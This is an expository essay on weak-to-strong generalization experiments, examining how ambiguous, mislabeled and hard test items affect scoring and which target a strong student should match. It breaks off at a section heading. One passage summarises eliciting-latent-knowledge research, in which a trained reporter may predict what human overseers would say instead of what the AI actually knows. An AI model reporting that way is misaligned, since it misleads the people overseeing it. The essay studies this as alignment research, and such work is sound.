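# What counts as success for a strong student on ambiguous weakly labeled items

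## The weak-to-strong experiment and the items that have no single right label

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a machine-learning model to outperform a less capable model whose labels it learned from. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "insulting" for a comment or "suspension bridge" for a photograph. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, named the phenomenon and set out the experiment that later work has kept.

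Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues were worried about models whose work no human could judge reliably, such as one that writes a million lines of very complicated code. In 2023 nobody had such a model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the system that surpasses its supervisor. OpenAI's plain-language announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), asks whether the large model will follow the intent behind its supervision even on problems where the small model can give only incomplete or flawed labels.

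The substitution is useful in practice because the experimenters hold an answer key and can check whether the large model went beyond its supervisor or merely copied it. That check depends on the answer key, and for some items it is unclear which label belongs in the key.

### Three models and one score

The experiment needs a labeled dataset and three models. The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on one task) on the dataset's own labels. In the language tasks, they trained it on half of the data and had it label the other half. The *strong student* is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels. The *strong ceiling* is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on the dataset's own labels, and its score represents what the large model can do when supervision doesn't limit it. They scored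 all three on the same held-out test items. They used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and three kinds of task: 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and human preferences between ChatGPT answers.

Training pushes the student to match its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat the supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fitted those labels perfectly would do no better than the supervisor. The hope is that the large model has already learned most of what the task requires in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to show it which task to do. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. In a small experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared two sets of weak labels with the same accuracy. One set came from a classifier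 that used a subset of the student's own features. Its errors were easy to imitate, and the student barely improved on it. In the other set, the errors were random flips, and the student averaged them out and scored well above the labels it had learned from.

To put a number on success, the team defined *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

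A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling.

In one of the paper's side experiments, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student was a linear classifier on top of features from a ResNet-50 network trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, and the remaining 10,000 served as the test set. AlexNet got 56.6% of the test images right, the student 60.7% and the ceiling 63.7%. The student therefore recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, or about 58% of the gap. In images, that is about 410 out of about 710.

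PGR can mislead because it is relative. When Burns and colleagues swapped in a stronger DINO network, the student's accuracy rose to 64.2%, but its PGR fell to 41.5% because the ceiling rose more, to 74.9%. PGR is negative when a student does worse than its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports a student that scored 62.2% on a set of yes/no questions where its supervisor scored 64.9% and the ceiling was 89.9%, for a PGR of about −11%. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

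The 2023 paper is a good source for the method, but not for how well weak-to-strong training works now. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a task of picking the better of two chat answers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full write-up by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, adds that one of the agents' better methods gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on a production model. Still, 0.97 is almost at the ceiling, and a score that high makes the answer key matter more, because sensible people can disagree about which of two chat answers is better.

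### Soft, hard and gold labels

The answer key consists of *gold labels*, the labels treated as true in the dataset. Each is usually one annotator's choice or a majority vote. Gold labels are less authoritative than their name suggests. In the ChatGPT preference data, the gold label records which answer the labeler preferred. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that when an ImageNet picture contains several objects, the choice of which one to label typically came from the search query that retrieved the picture.

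Labels can also be *hard* or *soft*. A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives a probability for each class, such as 0.7 for "insulting" and 0.3 for "not insulting". In the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's probabilities as soft labels to train their students. In the preference task, the soft label was the weak supervisor's probability that the second answer was better. For chess, they used hard labels, which were the moves that the weak model rated most likely.

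The experimenters use hard scoring in every case, counting an item as correct when the class the student favors matches the gold label. A student that puts a probability of 0.51 on the gold class therefore gets the same score as one that puts 0.99 on it, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the student was right to be unsure.

A soft label near 0.5 is also hard to interpret. The weak supervisor may be unable to tell the classes apart, or people may disagree about the item too. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the model.

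### Hard, mislabeled and ambiguous items

A student and a gold label can part ways for quite different reasons.

One chess puzzle in the 2023 paper has a difficulty rating of 2253, compared with 695 for the easy puzzle printed beside it. The best move is queen to f5. Most players would miss it, and a weak model probably would too, but a strong enough player can work out why it is best. This item is hard but clear, meaning that it has one defensible label. The experiment is designed for items like this, where everyone wants the student to depart from a supervisor that got it wrong.

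An ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge with the gold label "pier" is easy to classify but *mislabeled*, so a student that correctly outputs "suspension bridge" is marked wrong. Volkov and colleagues relabeled ImageNet's entire validation set, which supplied the images for the AlexNet calculation, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. If the 10,000 test images were typical, some 1,200 of them had a wrong label, which is more than the 710 that separate AlexNet from the ceiling. How far this shifts the PGR depends on how the three models divide on those images.

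Suppose someone replies to a stranger's post with "Spoken like a true politician." Annotators in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) worked from a definition of an insult as an "insulting, inflammatory, or negative comment towards a person or a group of people". Half of a group of careful readers using this definition might label the reply an insult because it calls the stranger slippery, while the other half might take it as ordinary teasing. The item is *ambiguous*, meaning that careful, informed annotators give it different labels and each label is defensible. Real comments are ambiguous fairly often. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers annotate just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages for toxic implications, and found on review that many of the apparent disagreements were defensible alternative readings.

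We can tell these cases apart by asking what would settle them. More skill settles the chess puzzle, and a second look settles the bridge. Neither helps with the politician remark, where only a narrower question would produce agreement. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, found the same problem in a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. Whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, for example, depends on what the benchmark means by "bear", and its original annotators were inconsistent. Among the questions whose gold answer was "yes", Neuhaus and Hein judged 9.3% of the labels wrong and a further 13.8% ambiguous. They corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions.

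An item can be both hard and mislabeled. One ImageNet snake had the gold label "Saharan horned viper" but was really a sidewinder, and non-experts can hardly tell the two species apart. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

It can be even harder to tell a mistake from a legitimate minority reading. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences and give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the reasons, including their own. In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator wrote that the first sentence contradicts the second but later withdrew the reason, although two of the other three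 thought it made sense. The study counts a label as an error when nobody who gave it still stands by their reason, so "contradiction" is an error here. It would have been a valid reading if the study had gone by the majority of the other annotators. Under the study's rule, 188 of the 500 items had at least one error, though the items came from a pool that already lacked agreement. With the errors removed, an average of 1.5 different labels remained per item, so some disagreement was left.

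A model's failure on an item is a poor guide to whether the item is hard, mislabeled or ambiguous. In one analysis, Burns and colleagues rated an item's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably predicts its gold label, and by that measure a mislabeled item would tend to look very hard. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that all 66 classifiers in one group failed on 1,892 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Of those on which the relabeling gave a definite verdict, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% in the set as a whole. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, and only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object. *Stands to Reason* (2025) describes something similar for idioms in text, where human annotators accepted many of the larger models' supposed errors as valid. This can happen even when most of a dataset is sound, because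 as models improve, they get the ordinary items right, and the faulty and ambiguous ones make up more of what is left.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses "ambiguous" in a second, unrelated sense, for items on which a model's confidence hovers in the middle range and fluctuates during training. Such items may be perfectly clear to people. For judging a student's answers, the relevant sense of ambiguity is disagreement among people.

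### What "wrong" means when people disagree

One property of good generalization, according to Burns and colleagues, is that the student should be able to disagree with the weak supervision "when the weak supervision is wrong". Lang and colleagues repeat this requirement almost word for word. *Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to decide when a student should rely on its supervisor, describes the key challenge as identifying which weak labels are correct. All three papers assume that a weak label is either correct or incorrect.

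For clear items, it is fair to call a weak label right or wrong. A weak label on the chess puzzle is wrong if it names any move other than the best one. On the bridge photograph, "pier" is wrong, even though the test gives credit for it. But suppose the weak supervisor puts 0.7 on "insulting" for the politician remark, and the gold label, from a single annotator, is "not insulting". The supervisor is then wrong according to the gold label, though another annotator might well have agreed with it. Since readers split evenly on the remark, neither answer is right, and the weak label's only fault is that 0.7 is too confident.

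The student could keep the weak label's 0.7 (reproduce it), move to 0.95 (sharpen it) or drop to 0.2 (override it). Accuracy rewards only the override, but it would have rewarded the other two if a different annotator had given the opposite gold label. Gold labels on such items are less arbitrary in some datasets, because the annotators share a habit, such as counting any jab at a named person as an insult. A "wrong" answer then departs from that habit, which is very different from failing to see the best move in a chess position.

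The weak supervisor in the experiment stands in for a person, which makes this more awkward. On the chess puzzle, that person lacks the skill to solve it, so a more capable model helps by correcting them. But a person who calls the politician remark insulting understands it and has taken one of two reasonable positions. The student's greater capability doesn't obviously justify overruling that person or being more confident than they are.

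## Finding out which items are ambiguous before scoring

An experimenter has to identify the ambiguous test items before scoring any model, because whether a student may overrule its supervisor depends on whether the item has one defensible label. This is hard with most datasets because they give only one gold label per item, which doesn't show whether the item is ambiguous. A comment that everyone finds insulting and one that about half of readers find insulting can both be labeled "insulting".

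To identify ambiguous items, several annotators label each item independently, from the same instructions, and write a sentence explaining each label. Some weeks later, they read everyone's reasons, with the names removed, and judge whether each reason supports its label. They can also withdraw labels they gave by mistake, such as by misreading a word or clicking the wrong option. If they still accept reasons for two different labels, the item is ambiguous.

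This is a lot of work, and it is tempting to stop after collecting the votes and treat any split as ambiguity.

### How little a few votes reveal

Suppose that 90% of the relevant population would give an item the same label, and that five people drawn at random vote on it. The chance that at least two of them dissent is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.081

So about 8% of such items will show a 3–2 split or worse for the majority label. When the population divides evenly between two labels, five votes can fall in 32 equally likely ways, and 12 of those give a 4–1 or 5–0 result, so 37.5% of evenly split items will look more or less settled.

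Because clear items usually outnumber ambiguous ones, many of the items flagged as ambiguous can be clear. In a test set with 900 items on which 90% of people agree and 100 on which people split evenly, collecting five votes per item would produce 3–2 splits on about 73 of the clear items and 62 of the evenly split ones. If 3–2 splits were flagged as ambiguous, more than half of the flagged items would be clear, and about 38 evenly split items would be missed.

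Three votes are even weaker evidence of ambiguity. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) treats a 2–1 split among three trained raters as a sign of genuine ambiguity, and finds such splits in 213 of 2,100 yes/no scoring decisions. Many of those 213 decisions may well be ambiguous, but if each rater independently made a mistake about 3.5% of the time, there would be just as many splits even if every decision had one clear answer.

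Real data roughly match this arithmetic. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 sentence pairs whose gold label rested on three votes out of five. Annotators decided whether the first sentence makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The majority label changed on 25% of the pairs from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other. One pair describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, followed by the claim that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. The new votes on another 3–2 item, about a person gliding under a parachute, split exactly 50–50.

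Items with unanimous votes can also be ambiguous. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) selected 12 items on which all five original annotators had agreed, to catch inattentive workers. At least ten new people labeled each one. The most popular label stayed the same on all 12, but some people chose other labels for legitimate reasons. In one item, the premise is that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. Neutral got 73% of the vote, but entailment got 23%, since museums usually draw crowds. With a 73% chance of each annotator choosing neutral, five annotators would all choose it about one time in five.

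The question's wording may have contributed to this. Jiang and colleagues asked whether the statement was "most likely to be true", while Nie and colleagues asked whether it was "definitely correct", which leaves less room for guesses about museums. The distribution of human labels therefore depends on the question as well as the population, so new annotators should work from the instructions that produced the gold labels.

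Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on subsets of the 100 votes per item. About 10 votes were enough to bring a model's probabilities close to the human shares, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn as well as it could which items divide people. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how polarized annotators are, also finds little improvement beyond 20. Kohli notes that most benchmarks collect three to five.

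Even 100 votes on an item can't show whether a dissenter was careless or thoughtful. Nie and colleagues screened their workers and kept testing them on items with near-total agreement, but the workers' average accuracy on those items levelled off at around 92%. The seven people who thought the woman with headphones was listening to music might have been careless or might have made a reasonable guess about what headphones are for, and someone would have to ask them to find out.

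### Reasons, review and slips

Oversights can account for most of the raw disagreement between annotators. In *ArabiGEE* (2026), two designers of a scheme for explaining Arabic grammar corrections separately annotated 1,000 word pairs and disagreed on 28% of them. They then reviewed the disagreements together and found that about 60% were oversights. Counting every disagreement as ambiguity would have marked about 280 pairs as ambiguous, but about 110 remained after the review.

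VariErr NLI (Weber-Genzel and colleagues) followed the whole procedure on a larger scale. Its four annotators spent about 26 hours each on the first round and wrote 1,933 reasons for their labels. In the second round, which took about 15 hours each, they stood by 1,712 of their own reasons, or 89%. The 500 items started with 878 labels, counting each label once per item however many annotators chose it, and 129 of these were errors under the study's rule. The study also reports 188 items with an error. This is more than the 129 label errors, so it must include items where someone withdrew a reason but the label survived.

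Removing the withdrawn labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a different filter, keeping a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted a reason for it. This raised agreement to 0.69 and left 642 labels. But a filter that requires majority approval will remove minority readings whether or not they are mistaken, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean cleaner data. Letting people withdraw their own labels seems better for finding ambiguous items.

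That rule has its own weakness, because some people are more willing than others to admit mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the VariErr data and found large differences between annotators in how often they rejected their own labels. By their estimates, a typical annotator withdraws about 7% of labels, while one who is a standard deviation more self-critical withdraws about 21%, and one a standard deviation less self-critical about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators. Still, a stubborn annotator's errors will look like ambiguity. An experimenter can guard against this by requiring at least one other person to accept the reason too.

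Reviewing reasons also catches errors that counting votes misses. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors. When they based the ranking on the other annotators' judgments of the reasons, 47 of the top 100 labels were real errors, compared with 35 when they used the 100 crowd votes that Nie and colleagues had collected for each item. So a few careful readers are better at finding errors, though a large crowd is better for estimating what share of people hold each view.

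Reviewing annotators' answers sometimes shows that they never disagreed. For 47 English comments in ToxiREX, Schouten and colleagues had annotators revisit their answers after seeing what the others had chosen. Before the review, the annotators had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the team corrected errors and counted different answers that were both right as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. For example, one annotator said a comment about an earthquake in Turkey described harm to Muslim Turks and another said it described President Erdogan's conduct, and the comment implied both. Such an item is still ambiguous if a test accepts only one label, but asking raters for every acceptable answer would remove much of the apparent disagreement.

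Not every team can run a second round, and some have looked for checks that take less work. In the hate-speech dataset that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines, annotators had highlighted the words that justified their label. Pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59 out of 1, against 0.57 for pairs who agreed. This suggests that annotators who disagreed read the posts alike but drew the line between "offensive" and "hateful" in different places. The overlap is good evidence about the dataset as a whole, but not about any single label. In the *CEI* (2026) benchmark, an item goes to an expert only when all three annotators choose different emotions, and otherwise gets the majority label. Most 2–1 splits therefore go unexamined, even though the lone dissenter could easily be either careless or right.

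### Modeling disagreement as a mixture

Some recent work tries to estimate statistically how much disagreement comes from each source. Chew and colleagues treat labeling as a measurement, like a survey answer. In their model, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on five quantities:

label ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the population's shared reading, and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's own stable departure from it. The term βⱼ is the item's difficulty or vagueness, which affects everyone. The term ρᵢ is the annotator's general habits, such as being strict, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary carelessness.

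Suppose two people label the remark "You're being ridiculous", and only one finds it offensive. If both give the same answers a month later, they probably have different standards (δ). If one of them switches, that person's first answer may have been a slip (σ). The procedure needs a second round of labels because the first shows only that the two people disagree, whichever the cause.

Chew and colleagues modeled which annotators accepted whose labels in VariErr and found that the judge's identity (variance 1.16) mattered about as much as the item (0.94). Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's labels more readily than others did. They conclude that several stable individual readings describe the task better than one shared truth, but concede that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*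 (2026), which scores answers against official health guidance, the question accounts for about 34% of the variation in scores and the annotator for only 1%. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the balance of item and annotator effects in one dataset holds for another.

Researchers can also estimate carelessness without collecting reasons. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of annotators, such as an age group, has one true label per item, and that each annotator either gives that label or answers carelessly. The simulated test data had 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. The method's estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes a single right answer for everyone. It did less well at recovering the minority's labels, which is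 unsurprising because only one of the five labels per item came from the minority on average. It also overestimated the amount of real disagreement when such disagreement was very rare.

The assumption about groups is restrictive. If the readers who find "Spoken like a true politician" insulting don't belong to any recorded group, the model will tend to attribute their view to carelessness. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe a related circularity. People infer that a task is subjective because annotators disagree, then treat the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective. A statistical model can't avoid this circularity unless its data include something besides the votes, such as repeated judgments or reasons.

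### Why model confidence is a poor substitute

The probabilities that the experiment's models already produce are only a rough guide to which items are ambiguous. A weak label near 0.5 may just mean that the supervisor lacks the ability to decide, and other models' confidence is also loosely related to ambiguity.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with human votes on two datasets, one of everyday objects and animals and one of facial expressions. All eight models agreed with each other on 50.4% of the object images and 33.5% of the faces even though the human annotators were divided. The first figure is less serious than it sounds because each object image had 51 votes, and Singh and Pakrashi counted people as divided if even one dissented. If annotators made mistakes 1% of the time, 40% of perfectly clear images would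 count as divided.

The correlations they report are more informative. They ranked images by how uncertain a model was and by how much people disagreed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.35 for objects and 0.41 to 0.55 for faces, where 1 would mean the same order. Model uncertainty is therefore somewhat related to human disagreement, but not closely enough to sort individual items. A confidence cutoff of 0.95 kept 84% of the object images, and the average human disagreement among those was still three quarters of the level in the full set.

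Language models show a similar pattern. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), the uncertainty of four models with no training on the task correlated with human uncertainty at 0.20 to 0.24, while a smaller model fine-tuned for the task reached 0.47. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that a model may settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer it confidently. Its uncertainty is then lower than on questions it simply gets wrong.

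*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that 13 language models disagree much more on texts that people disagree about. Disagreement among models could therefore help an experimenter choose which items to send to annotators first. But it doesn't show that a particular item is ambiguous, because models also disagree when only some of them can find the answer.

People don't reliably see ambiguity where a model's probabilities indicate it. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* examines synthetic digits made by blending two numerals, with labels drawn from a model's probabilities. When people relabeled a sample, the majority label changed on about 33% of the images, compared with 3% for ordinary handwritten digits. The annotators all agreed on about a fifth of the supposedly ambiguous images.

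Using the student's confidence to identify ambiguous items is worse, because that confidence then affects which of its answers count. Suppose a student gets 850 of 1,000 clear items right. On 200 of them it is unsure and gets 100 right, no better than a coin flip. If the experimenter excludes those 200 as "ambiguous", the score rises from 85% to almost 94%, although the student has not improved. A contested item on which the student is confident, however, stays in the test. Reviewing only the items that the student got wrong is a milder version of the same mistake, since it leaves in the contested items on which the student happened to match the gold label.

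Models may be more useful as assistants in the review. Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave GPT-4 the annotators' reasons and asked how much sense each one made. Of the 100 labels it rated most doubtful, 46 were errors, almost as many as the human reviewers found, though its ranking of the full list was clearly worse than theirs. The best method based on how a small classifier learned the labels found 24. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4. But GPT-4 worked from reasons that people had written, and the annotators' own later judgments determined which labels counted as errors.

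### Items whose status stays unknown

Calling an item clear takes more evidence than calling it ambiguous. Two annotators with opposing reasons that survive review are enough to show that an item has two defensible labels, but agreement among a few people is weak evidence that it has only one. At the usual 95% level, five unanimous votes are still compatible with a dissenting share of up to 45% among all annotators, and twenty with up to 14%. The experimenter also has to decide how much dissent to tolerate, since the museum example suggests that somebody will find a defensible second reading of almost anything, and should do so before anyone sees the student's answers.

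An item can be called clear without a vote if an outside check confirms its answer, as when a strong chess program confirms the best move or a biologist identifies a snake. But many items can't be called clear by either a vote or an outside check, including every item in a dataset that has only one label per item and no such check.

Items that can't yet be classed as clear or ambiguous should form a third group, marked "unknown", with its own count and score. Treating them as clear would penalize the student for disagreements that may be legitimate, but if they were treated as ambiguous, the student would be excused for failing on hard items. An item should leave the group only when new votes, reasons or outside evidence settle whether it is ambiguous.

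If there is no money to review the whole group, annotators can still review a random sample. Suppose they review 200 of 2,000 unknown items and find 30 ambiguous. The experimenter can then estimate that about 15% of the group is ambiguous, give or take five percentage points, but won't know which of the other 1,800 items are ambiguous.

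## Choosing the target: reproduce, sharpen or override

After sorting the items, the experimenter still has to decide what the student should do with the ambiguous ones. If the weak label for "insulting" is 0.6, the student could reproduce it, sharpen it to 0.99 or override it with 0.2.

The student can also express less confidence by moving its answer toward 0.5, say to 0.55, or it can abstain. An answer near 0.5 is as hard to interpret as a weak label near 0.5, but an abstention can be more specific. In one task of *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images and text, the possible answers are "decidable" and "underdetermined". A model can therefore answer that the policy doesn't settle a case, and that answer can be wrong.

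Which response counts as success depends on the item and on the supervisor's confidence:

| Item | Weak label | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Confident, such as 0.95 | Reproduce it if it favors the right answer; override it if it doesn't |
| Clear | Unsure, such as 0.6 | Sharpen it if it leans the right way; override it if it doesn't |
| Ambiguous | Confident, such as 0.95 | If the target is the human split, move to that split, which usually means less confidence; if the target is a single verdict, keep or switch sides to match it |
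| Ambiguous | Unsure, such as 0.6 | Reproduce it if the target is the human split and people divide about 60/40; otherwise move to whatever the target is |

For clear items, the table applies only when the student can find the answer. A student that can't should stay unsure or abstain, because an answer of 0.99 would be right only by luck. For ambiguous items, success isn't defined until the experimenter chooses a target.

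### Reporting what the model knows

One natural proposal is that the student should report what it knows. Burns and colleagues want it to learn the supervisor's intent without copying the supervisor's mistakes, and they intuitively describe the strong ceiling as "everything the strong model knows".

The theory behind this comes partly from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the AI might know this even though the video looks normal. Its developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault. The reporter could be a direct translator, which puts the AI's understanding of the situation into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would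 say. Both give the same answers when people can see what is going on, but only the direct translator is right when the video is misleading. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training will favor the human simulator, because its answers reproduce those mistakes and so match the labels better.

Friedl and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as an AI that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. This makes sense for a question like whether a diamond is in a vault, which has a definite answer. Christiano and colleagues chose such questions partly because they aren't "philosophically fraught". A commenter in *ARC's first technical report*, the online discussion of their work, explains that the approach relies on "narrow" questions having unambiguous answers.

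Contested items don't fit this description. A model could know everything about the remark "Spoken like a true politician", including who wrote it and why, and still find no further fact about whether it counts as an insult. But it could know how readers would divide. Although predicting what people would say is a failure when the question is about the diamond, it may be what the experimenter wants for the remark.

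Research on human disagreement starts from ambiguous items. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all hold. A single true label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?", but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" It also works poorly when an annotator has to mark "I'm just mad at my agent" as a yes or no answer to "Everything ok?" In Plank's view, the spread of answers is information, and reducing it to one label discards that information.

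Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself, because it reflects real differences in what people value. They cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure annotation error. If so, annotators legitimately disagreed on over a fifth of the examples, which is a lot for an experiment that scores students against one preferred answer. Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, proposes assuming that no true target objectively exists, but this seems much too strong for chess puzzles.

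These views mostly concern different items, so they conflict less than they seem to. Where an item has a factual answer, the student should give its best estimate of that answer. On contested items, the facts it can estimate include how people answer. That still leaves several possible targets. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that the choice depends on what the model is for. In one of their examples, a model that sorted Martian terrain into 14 types reached 74% accuracy, and a new model reached 92% after the researchers merged the types into 5. Neither set of labels is right until someone specifies which distinctions matter, for instance to people choosing a rover's landing site.

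### The majority verdict

The simplest target is the label most people would choose, and the case for it is practical. A moderator has to leave a comment up or take it down, and siding with the majority on an item that splits people 70/30 satisfies 70 out of 100 instead of 30.

But a majority verdict treats a 51–49 split like a 99–1 split. It is also hard to establish with few votes, because many 3–2 majorities change when more people vote. Plank defends majority voting only for questions on which people largely agree, where the choice of target matters least.

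Courts face the same problem and handle it fairly well. Xu and colleagues point out that when judges can't agree, they issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions. A student could likewise give the majority's answer and its own estimate of the split. This answers much of the complaint about lost information, but the experimenter then has to check the estimate as well as the answer.

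### The human label distribution

The second target is the split in people's judgments. If 70% of the relevant people would call a comment insulting, the student should answer 0.7. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of a hidden true label. The best argument for this seems to be that the split is a fact about people, so a student can get it right or wrong even though neither label is wrong.

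Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on either the full spread of human labels or the majority label alone, using three datasets: object photographs, politeness ratings and the sentence pairs for which Nie and colleagues collected 100 votes each. Training on the spread brought the classifiers' probabilities closer to the human ones. KL divergence, a measure of the gap between them, fell by about 32% for the photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentence pairs. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but only the photographs reach that figure.) This is weak evidence about which target is correct, because a classifier trained to match human shares should end up nearer to them. The more useful finding is that accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and hardly changed on the other two datasets.

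A more capable student won't necessarily come closer to the human split. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models on 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed. On questions where annotators mostly agreed, the largest model in each family was the best or nearly the best. Annotators were divided on whether a post was intolerant, and on that question a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had a squared error of 0.17 against the human shares, while the 27-billion-parameter version had 0.31. The Qwen family showed the same pattern on that question, but its largest model was the best on the other two contested ones. The study is small, and each model's probability was an average over only five runs, but the results are a reason to check the student's distribution even when the student is highly capable.

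The votes can also misrepresent what readers think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish asking people to pick one answer from asking them to mark every answer they find reasonable. Suppose that, out of 100 readers, 30 think only "insulting" is reasonable, 20 think only "not insulting" is, and 50 would accept either. If the 50 all choose "insulting" when they have to pick, the vote is 80–20. If they all choose "not insulting", it is 30–70. The readers hold the same views in both cases, so a student that matches the vote may be matching how people choose when they would accept either answer.

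The experimenter can deal with this by collecting all the answers each person finds reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend considering. Removing slips also helps. Ivey and colleagues cleaned their data with a method that keeps disagreements between groups, and found that models trained on it did significantly better than models trained on conventionally combined labels. Both steps make the target better defined, though measuring a distribution still takes a lot of work.

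### The set of defensible answers

If people can accept more than one answer, perhaps the student should get credit for any of them. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, apply this idea to moderation at Reddit, where they work. They call a decision defensible if it follows from the written rules and past precedents without extra premises. Removing a post and leaving it up can both meet this standard.

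One study used a language model to audit more than 193,000 moderation decisions by another model. In one sample, the moderating model disagreed with human moderators on 6,760 posts, all of which ordinary scoring would have counted as errors. The auditor found the moderating model's decision defensible in 5,449 of them, or 80.6%.

This target may be too easy. When both answers are defensible, a coin flip would do as well as the student, so a single choice between them doesn't measure ability. The experimenter should leave such an item out of any score that is meant to measure it. The auditor might also be lenient, which would make every model look good. Reddit's results show that the auditor doesn't accept every decision, because in about 6% of cases the model agreed with the human but the auditor found no basis for the decision in the rules.

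In a stricter version, the student must list every defensible answer. It fails if it lists only "insulting" for the politician remark, or if it adds "not insulting" for a comment where no careful reader would defend that answer. This version can also reveal when a student has sharpened a weak label so far that it no longer recognizes the other reading.

### A ruling under a written policy

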